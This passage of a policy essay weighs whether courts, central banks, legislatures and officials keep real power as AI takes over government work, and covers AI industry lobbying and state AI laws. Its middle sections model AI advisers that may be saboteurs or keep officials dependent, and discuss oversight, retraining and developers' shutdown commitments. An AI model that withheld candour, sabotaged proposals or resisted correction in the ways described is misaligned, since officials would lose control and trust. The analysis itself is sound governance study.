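Voters punish candidates for undemocratic positions, though not heavily. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had Americans choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring rulings by judges appointed by the other party. These candidates lost about 12% of their votes on average, which would be enough to decide a close election but not a safe one.

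#### Disputed court orders in 2025 and 2026

American courts have recently had trouble getting the federal government to obey them. In March 2025 the government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his deportation to that country. In April the Supreme Court required the government to facilitate his release. Officials argued for weeks that this obliged them to do very little, and they brought him back in June to face criminal charges.

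In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officials were accused of flouting the courts in about a third of the more than 160 lawsuits in which a judge had made a substantive ruling. Some of those accusations may have been wrong. But in January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases. He had also ordered the agency's acting head to appear in court over one detainee, and cancelled the hearing after ICE released the man.

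The administration has mostly delayed complying with court orders or read them narrowly, and has rarely claimed a right to ignore them. It has also complied with some expensive rulings. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law didn't authorise the president's tariffs. The government obeyed and stopped collecting tariffs under that law, but the president created a seesaw effect by announcing a new worldwide tariff under a different one.

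### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

The most direct recent test of central bank independence is President Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve. The law gives governors 14-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of mortgage fraud, saying that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her main residence. Trump demanded her resignation on social media within half an hour and sent her a letter of dismissal five days later. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and the lower courts kept her in office.

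On June 29, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by five votes to four, that Cook could stay in her post while the case continued. The government had argued that courts couldn't review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough to justify dismissal, and that courts couldn't keep a dismissed governor in her post during a lawsuit. The Court rejected all three arguments because accepting any of them would have let a president dismiss governors more or less at will. It set a substantial threshold for "cause", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

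But the decision rested on procedure. The president hadn't explained the evidence to Cook or given her a proper chance to reply. The justices didn't decide whether the accusation was true or whether it would justify her removal, and they noted in a footnote that the president may try again.

In October, the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to question Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, according to Rugaber's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are the president's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. In November, Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks firing*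 (2026) reported that both sides have asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold. The White House has scheduled the hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026), and its officials have threatened to go ahead without her.

So far the legal protection has worked. The president wanted Cook out and has had to wait more than a year. He has also wanted lower interest rates, but in September 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, led by Kevin Warsh, whom he had appointed chairman that year, voted unanimously to raise them. The vote is stronger evidence of de facto independence than the court case, because Warsh went against the known wishes of the president who appointed him. The Justice Department had also tried to investigate the previous chairman, Jerome Powell, over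 testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out its subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*.

The courts had an easier task with Cook than with Abrego Garcia. They could keep her in office just by blocking her dismissal, because the Federal Reserve sets its own budget and could go on paying her and letting her vote. The courts needed the executive to act in another country to free Abrego Garcia. This fits the earlier point that an office has the most real authority when it only has to refuse.

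On the day the Supreme Court ruled for Cook, it upheld the president's firings of the heads of other independent agencies (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). An agency that Congress created to regulate AI companies might therefore have much less independence than the Federal Reserve. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve might not solve this, because the Court left open whether the bank could have regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

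### Who would punish a breach under full automation?

Legal independence seems to matter most where a government is tempted to violate it but someone can punish the government for doing so. Whether that independence lasts under full automation therefore depends on who could punish violations.

Lenders are one such group. The US government created its first national bank during the Revolutionary War, after it had printed so much money that its currency was almost worthless and it could hardly borrow. It gave control of the bank to directors who answered only to private shareholders, because lenders would not trust a bank run by politicians. A government that interferes with its central bank today can likewise expect investors to demand higher interest.

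How much this would matter under full automation depends on taxes. A government that collected a large income from AI might not need to borrow, so lenders would have little influence over it. A government that failed to tax AI while its revenue from wages disappeared would have to borrow heavily, and lenders might restrain it more than they restrain governments now. The second government would probably have the more independent central bank, but it would also have lost to the owners of AI over taxes.

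Those owners might not defend the central bank very hard. Much of their wealth would be in machines and company shares, which tend to hold their value better than cash when prices rise. People living on a basic income would have more to lose from inflation, unless the law raised their payments with prices, but they would have less power to object. Owners have a better reason to defend courts, because they need them to uphold contracts and property rights. They have no similar reason to care whether the government obeys a ruling about a deportee or a welfare payment. Courts might then keep their independence in commercial cases while losing it in the cases that matter most to everyone else.

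Politicians can also protect institutions they expect to need later. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg describes independent courts as a form of insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants judges its opponents can't control. This motive doesn't depend on human labour, so it could survive full automation, but only while the ruling party has a real chance of losing.

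Voters without jobs can still punish a government, but they don't always side with the independent institution. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, saying that the bank made the rich richer at the expense of farmers and labourers. Voters easily re-elected Jackson, who had broken no law, and the bank soon lost its national role. The Supreme Court blames his campaign against the bank for much of the financial instability of the following decades, but his supporters were not obviously wrong to distrust a bank whose private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. A candidate in an automated economy could make a similar case against a central bank that seemed to protect the owners of AI.

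Congress might have to revise the Federal Reserve's mandate. The law requires the bank to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices, and the employment goal would mean little if hardly anyone worked. In revising the mandate, legislators could also change the rules on governors' tenure. Even without such changes, the bank might by then have less influence if markets had grown too large for it to steer.

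In the model of central bank reform, countries with strong checks on politicians are near the bottom row of the table, where the central bank law seems to do nothing. If automation weakened those checks, such a country would move up to the rows where the law prevents a good deal of inflation. If the checks kept weakening, the law would again make little difference. Legal independence might therefore do the most good during the transition, while voters, lenders and rival politicians could still punish a government for violating it. Even then, an AI company that failed to influence the central bank could ask the government for cheap electricity, public contracts or legal exemptions.

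## Who carries out the orders when AI systems staff the state?

When a government gives in to a court or a central bank, somebody still has to stop collecting the tariff, release the prisoner or make the payment. The staff who do this also supply most of the information their superiors use to make decisions. If AI systems took over both jobs, then ministers, judges and legislators would depend on them to know what to order and to have those orders carried out.

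### Approving what someone else proposes

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how people can keep the legal right to make a decision but lose control of it. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. When she approves his proposal without examining it, he has the real authority. Aghion and Tirole remark that even a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

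In their model, a superior and an adviser choose among several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would do serious harm, so neither would choose without that knowledge. With probability E, the superior learns what each project would do and picks her favourite. With probability e, the adviser learns this and proposes his own favourite. If she is uninformed, she approves whatever he proposes.

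Suppose an official is informed in 5% of cases and her AI adviser in 95%. The adviser's proposal then takes effect unexamined in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. The official makes her own choice in 5%, and in the remaining 5% or so, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

How much she loses depends on how far the two share aims. Let α here stand for the part of her best possible result that she gets, on average, when the adviser chooses. Leaving aside the cost of studying the projects, her overall result, as a share of the best possible, is

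E + (1 − E) · e · α

| Shared aims (α) | Official informed in 5% of cases | Official informed in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 55% |

An official whose adviser shares all her aims loses very little by being ignorant. She has hardly any real authority, but she gets nearly everything she would have chosen. Her own knowledge matters much more when the adviser's aims differ from hers.

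Without an adviser, the official in the first column would get only 5%. Even an adviser who shares few of her aims would improve on that, so she has good reason to accept one and give up control without being tricked or forced.

This reasoning assumes that α is above zero, meaning that an unexamined proposal does some good on average. Real officials would be unsure of this. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that α is 0.9 and a 10% chance that the adviser is a saboteur, whose proposals do as much harm as the official's best project does good. On average a proposal is still worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.71, so she approves it. If a saboteur could do ten times as much harm, the average would fall to −0.19 and she should refuse. So it may be reasonable to approve an AI system's parking rules without reading them, but not its plans for the army.

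### Why officials would check less and less

A good adviser also gives the official less reason to learn anything herself. In the model, the benefit of being slightly better informed is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is how often the adviser is informed. This equals 1 with no adviser and about 0.15 with an adviser who is informed 95% of the time and has an α of 0.9. With the benefit reduced by roughly 85%, the official might not stay informed in even 5% of cases.

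The adviser may also be unwilling to help her learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who is informed 95% of the time gains from educating his superior only if her favourite project gives him more than 95% of what his own would. Otherwise he does better keeping her dependent on him. An AI adviser might have no such private interest, and developers can train it to be candid. Davidson expects roughly this when he relies on truthful advisers. But if the adviser favours the company that built it, the model gives a reason to expect less candour.

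According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate also gains real authority when a superior has too many decisions to look into each, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. AI administration would probably involve many fast decisions, and constitutions deliberately create several superiors. If the president, the legislature and a court all had to agree on any change to the government's AI, to prevent one of them from capturing it, the AI would therefore also have more freedom from all three.

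Officials could instead let AI systems act first and reverse the decisions that turn out badly. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and compare it to a legislature that can impeach a president but rarely does because impeachment is so disruptive. Officials would let a mistake stand if reversing it would do more harm than the mistake itself. Reversals would become more disruptive as agencies lost the people who knew how to do the work by hand. A minister might have an off switch for the system that pays pensions but be unable to use it, because no one else could pay them.

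As a rough test, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted differently and isn't under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules is only a tool of the people who installed it. By this test, the official who approves 90% of proposals unread may still hold power, like the pension trustees who can replace their AI system, but the minister with the unusable switch probably doesn't.

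### Staff who can say no

A human subordinate can also refuse to do what his superior decides. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon, who wrote in the 1950s that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". If an order falls outside that area, the boss still has his title but can't get the work done.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional right to end it by a vote. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the legislators out. The soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided force, and within about three hours 190 legislators had met and voted unanimously to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted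 and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. The Assembly's ability to use its legal right depended on how forcefully the soldiers carried out their orders.

One official's refusal often does not stop an order. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line obeyed. But the public saw from their departures that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

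Refusal works best when an order needs many people to carry it out. If ten people must all cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the order succeeds only about 35% of the time. In practice, soldiers and clerks don't decide independently. Like the citizens in Weingast's game, they are much more willing to refuse when they expect their colleagues to refuse too, so obedience can look complete until it suddenly collapses. A ruler who can't tell how close he is to that collapse has reason to be careful about what he orders.

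Staff can refuse good orders too, as Southern registrars did when they turned away qualified black voters. So human staff limit the power of everyone who gives orders, including courts and legislatures that are trying to protect people.

Obedient machines would remove the limit that people's ability to refuse orders places on a government, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about soldiers and police. An automated office might also have no one who could resign or talk to a journalist. Losing the possibility of refusal could be more dangerous than losing the government's dependence on taxes. Tax dependence gives a government a reason to treat citizens well, but refusal can stop a government that has no such reason. Automation wouldn't have to be complete, since a ruler might need machines only for the orders that people were likely to refuse.

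Competition could push democracies in this direction too. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. A democracy that deployed such weapons for this reason would be safer from foreign armies, but it would need a new way to protect itself from its own military.

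### AI that obeys the law and not its commander

Developers could try to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. They worry about agents that would do things on request that would be crimes if a person did them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are stricter about the state, arguing that nobody should entrust AI agents with government power without first verifying that they will obey the law even when instructed not to.

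Suppose a minister tells the system that runs a benefits agency to stop paying people in towns that voted against her. A clerk might obey for fear of losing his job. A law-following system would check the statute, find that these people were entitled to the money, and keep paying. Nobody could sway it with bribes or threats. If every agency worked this way, legislation would take effect more reliably than it ever has with human staff, and de jure power would gain at the expense of de facto power.

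The law normally places duties on people and companies, and an AI system is neither. Hernandez Delgado (2025) writes in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the proposal's central innovation is to make AI agents legal actors without making them legal persons, so they would have legal duties but not the full rights of a person. This avoids giving AI systems property rights of their own, which Roger and Douglas worried about.

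The harder problem is who decides what the law means. Officials read the Abrego Garcia order narrowly, and an AI system in their place would also have had to choose a reading. If it accepted the executive's lawyers as the authority, the president could get it to treat almost any order as lawful by asking them for an opinion. If it trusted its own judgement, it would in effect be an unappointed judge. Following the courts looks safest, but courts are slow, and a system that stopped to ask about every doubtful case could hardly govern. The system could perhaps act on routine matters and wait for a ruling only where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

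Somebody also has to be able to correct the system when it gets the law wrong, and the same access could be used to make it obey unlawful orders. Accepting shutdown is less of a problem than accepting retraining. If a system refuses a minister's illegal order and then lets her switch it off, she loses its help without getting what she wanted. If she can retrain it overnight, its refusal only delays her until the next day. So the protection depends mostly on who may retrain the systems and whether anyone else would find out.

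Law-following would also protect people only as well as the law does. Human staff sometimes refuse lawful orders because the orders are cruel. A law-following AI registrar in Mississippi in 1950 would have ignored the Klan and would not have done white applicants the favours that human registrars did. But unless it judged the literacy test unconstitutional, it would have given the test to every applicant. That would have been fairer than what happened, but it would still have kept many people from voting. Rich people would have even more to gain from influencing the legislature, because staff would no longer obstruct a statute out of factional loyalty or sympathy once it had passed.

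The legal scholar Scott Veitch doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that the decisions of such systems are neither legal nor illegal, because the systems have no legal personality and sanctions don't affect them. He expects authoritarian states to lose control in the same way as democracies. His argument about law seems too strong. Legislatures have created new kinds of duty-holder before, such as companies, and O'Keefe and his coauthors rely more on how AI systems are designed than on fear of punishment.

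Veitch is more persuasive about dependence. Governments adopt AI in health, tax and defence for its promised efficiency, then find it increasingly hard to remove. He cites an executive at Palantir, a data company with many government contracts, who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the US government's "central operating system". A state that dependent on a supplier could have excellent AI laws but no practical way to enforce them against it.

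O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered. It is best read as a description of what a government would need before replacing its staff with AI systems, and no one has shown that current methods can meet that requirement.

### Legislators and judges with their own advisers

AI could also make officials better informed. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) would rather a legislator draft bills with a trustworthy AI tool that he alone controls than rely on lobbyists controlled by a corporate patron. The tool could turn his principles into legal language and help him take in the views of many more constituents.

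In the earlier example, such a tool raises E. Suppose a legislator's own AI lets her understand 80% of the proposals that reach her instead of 5%. An agency's proposal then stands unexamined only 19% of the time. If the agency's system has an α of 0.5, her result improves from 50% to almost 90% of the best possible. This assumes that her tool shares her aims. If the same company supplied both systems, they might have the same blind spots and loyalties, and she would feel more confident without gaining much control.

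Legislatures have already started using AI. Schneier and Sanders report that Brazil passed a law written entirely by AI in 2023, and that within about a year the French government had produced a model to help parliament handle amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI, and another two-fifths were considering it. Schneier and Sanders warn that offices that use AI mainly to write up what party leaders or interest groups want will hand their power to them.

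Judges use AI too. A Colombian judge did so publicly in 2023, and in 2024 the American federal judge Kevin Newsom began asking chatbots for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words. Judges may have no duty to disclose this. Schneier and Sanders worry little about independent judges choosing their own tools, but they do worry about a dominant product from a large technology company spreading through the courts. Lazar's remarks on scale support their concern, because a slight influence over each of very many people can add up to a great deal of power. If a model nudged each judge towards siding with employers in one case out of a hundred, the effect would be almost impossible to notice in any single courtroom.

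In these examples, AI helps people who still do the job, which fits late 2026 better than a fully automated state does. Under full automation, the legislator's tool would have to keep up with agency systems that were improving just as fast, and she would have to choose which AI to believe. She would still have some control, just as a patient who can't judge a treatment can get a second opinion, but only if the AIs advising her were independent of each other and she had some way to tell which had been right.

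### What developers had promised by late 2026

The companies that build the leading models publish documents on how the models should behave, and these documents now deal directly with human control. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

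*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. A new section requires OpenAI's models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report evidence that a model is misaligned or that oversight has been compromised. The models may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. When a person appears to be making a mistake, a model should point it out and let the person decide. The highest-ranking rules now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws.

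This covers part of what a law-following state would need, but the chain of command starts with OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, that developers direct applications within those boundaries, and that users come after developers. A ministry that ran on these models would be a customer, with less authority over them than a private company. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but if the models staffed a state, the company could change how officials' orders were carried out by revising a document that no legislature had voted on.

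The Spec also describes a goal, since OpenAI writes that the models it has in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code on keeping people in control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

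The comparison with a constitution raises James Madison's old question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop people who want more power. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, opened *Introducing Intelligence Age* with that question in August (Ball, 2026). Madison was writing about the limits that constitutions set on each branch of government, and his answer was to give every branch the means and the motive to resist the others. For AI, this might mean that the courts, the legislature and the executive each run separate systems that the other two can't retrain. None of the company documents could arrange that, because it is a decision for governments.

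### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November, AI executives argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

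Executives elsewhere objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei answered the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He argued that even if an autocracy could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it finish a particular task, such as driving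 a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*). All of these executives have a commercial interest in how the public sees them, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. They say they want quite similar things, and they all sell products that take over more and more work.

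Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is much less clear inside a government than it is for a car, because most governing consists of tasks. Schneier and Sanders describe a 2025 programme in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, that pays companies for using AI to reject requests for treatment that the AI classifies as wasteful. Reviewing one request is a task, but a system that reviewed the requests of millions of patients would be setting much of the country's health policy, even if officials could overrule any of its decisions.

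## Is AI wealth already buying power over legislatures?

Legislatures write the rules for the companies that build AI, and those companies have started to spend heavily on politics. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that owners will spend more when the law threatens their income. The United States offers an early, partial test of this prediction, because in 2025 and 2026 several states passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers and many voters turned against data centres.

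### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and their earnings in the last quarter were 38% higher than a year earlier. The watchdog group POGO's investigation, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, about the same as in the previous quarter.

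The increase fits the prediction, but companies may lobby more just because they are growing. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. If that is right, revenue has grown faster than the three companies' lobbying. Companies also lobby for contracts. Anthropic's disclosures included defence procurement and AI in health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

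Government action did set off one burst of lobbying. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while the company rushed to negotiate. The reform group Issue One counted $1.97 million of lobbying by Anthropic that quarter, a record for the company, though some of that spending must have come before the controls. The episode also shows that a government department could interrupt the main business of a company worth close to $1 trillion. But officials acted without a vote in Congress, so this is better evidence that the law still binds AI companies than that voters control how officials use the law.

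The sums are tiny compared with what is at stake. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in the 1970s why American interest groups spend so little on politics when a favourable law can be worth so much. In the model's terms, AI companies may spend little because an extra dollar buys very little influence, or because each company leaves the expense to the others. There may also be no law with a real chance of passing that would cost them much. In that case, their spending could rise very quickly once a legislature seriously tried to tax AI income.

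### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry has put much more money into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on such spending, calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors ahead of the November 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

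Part of the difference is money that the groups kept or cannot spend on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, still had just over $20 million after the vote. Sledge (2026) noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. State politics has attracted money too. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

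The donors did not all want the same thing. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes that side's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

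Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted despite being outspent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had not promised to undo the law. By Sledge's count, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries went into this race, where two groups of AI investors were working against each other, an expense that the model's unanimous elite would not have.

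The table lists some other races that AI-focused groups entered, with figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by AI-focused groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
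| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 against her from a group that wants stricter rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Evans lost |

These results are weak evidence that AI money had no effect, because all five losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). They still look bad for the industry, and Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A better test of the money's effect would compare these races with similar ones that the AI groups stayed out of.

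Win counts can also overstate a group's influence if it mostly backs candidates who were already likely to win. The AI groups copied their approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which reported backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

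Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win can't change the result, though it may make the winner friendlier to the donor. A large fund can also influence legislators it never attacks. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it, and that its defeats in November have weakened that fear. If the AI groups had the same power, its main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced, which election results wouldn't show.

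### What three states enacted

While this money was building up, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws are weaker than some of their supporters wanted.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

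Two years earlier, the same legislator, Scott Wiener, had proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, made them hire independent auditors every year, and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 also began with an audit requirement, but Wiener dropped it before the final vote. Anthropic then endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it.

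New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version it passed banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death of 100 people, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the law to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California usually requires. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

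Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Illinois thus adopted a requirement that California's legislators had twice failed to get into law, and did so within a year of SB 53. A company that wants to block a rule has to defeat it in every state where it does business. The rule's supporters may need to win only once, because a developer that must hire auditors for Illinois has already done most of the work that other states might require.

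This is closer to partial cancellation than to the complete cancellation in the simplest version of the model. The companies got narrower laws that cost them less, but they didn't prevent legislation altogether. Lobbying may not have caused every change. Newsom said that SB 1047 focused on a model's size instead of how people used it, and Hochul had reason to want rules like California's so that companies wouldn't face two different systems.

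The laws are also a mild test of legal power. A fine of $1 million is about a millionth of what OpenAI or Anthropic is worth, and the largest developers were already publishing safety plans before California required it. Their compliance with these laws would show little about whether they would obey an expensive one.

### Attempts to override the states

An industry that can't win in every state can ask the federal government to override state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans made another attempt that November. It also failed. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

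In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more balanced proposal as a draft bill. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In early November, Leading the Future was still asking for a national law to replace the state ones.

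The federal government can put pressure on states without a new statute. In July the administration proposed action against state AI laws it considers ideological and singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado had already repealed that law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The state had passed it in 2024 and postponed it after businesses objected. The law would have affected more companies than any other state law discussed here because it covered ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI developers, which may be why it was the one repealed.

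Courts have been less accommodating. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Minnesota from banning AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI. A federal judge refused to block the ban, finding that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Another judge refused to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes xAI's appeal. Neither decision settles whether the law at issue is valid, but the Minnesota judge refused to suspend a state law even though the federal government sided with the richest man in the world.

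### Refusing to let companies build

An AI company can lose far more from being refused permission to build than from a rule about safety reports. Data centres need land, water and a great deal of electricity. American towns control zoning, while states issue environmental permits and regulate electricity companies, so either a town or a state can block a project.

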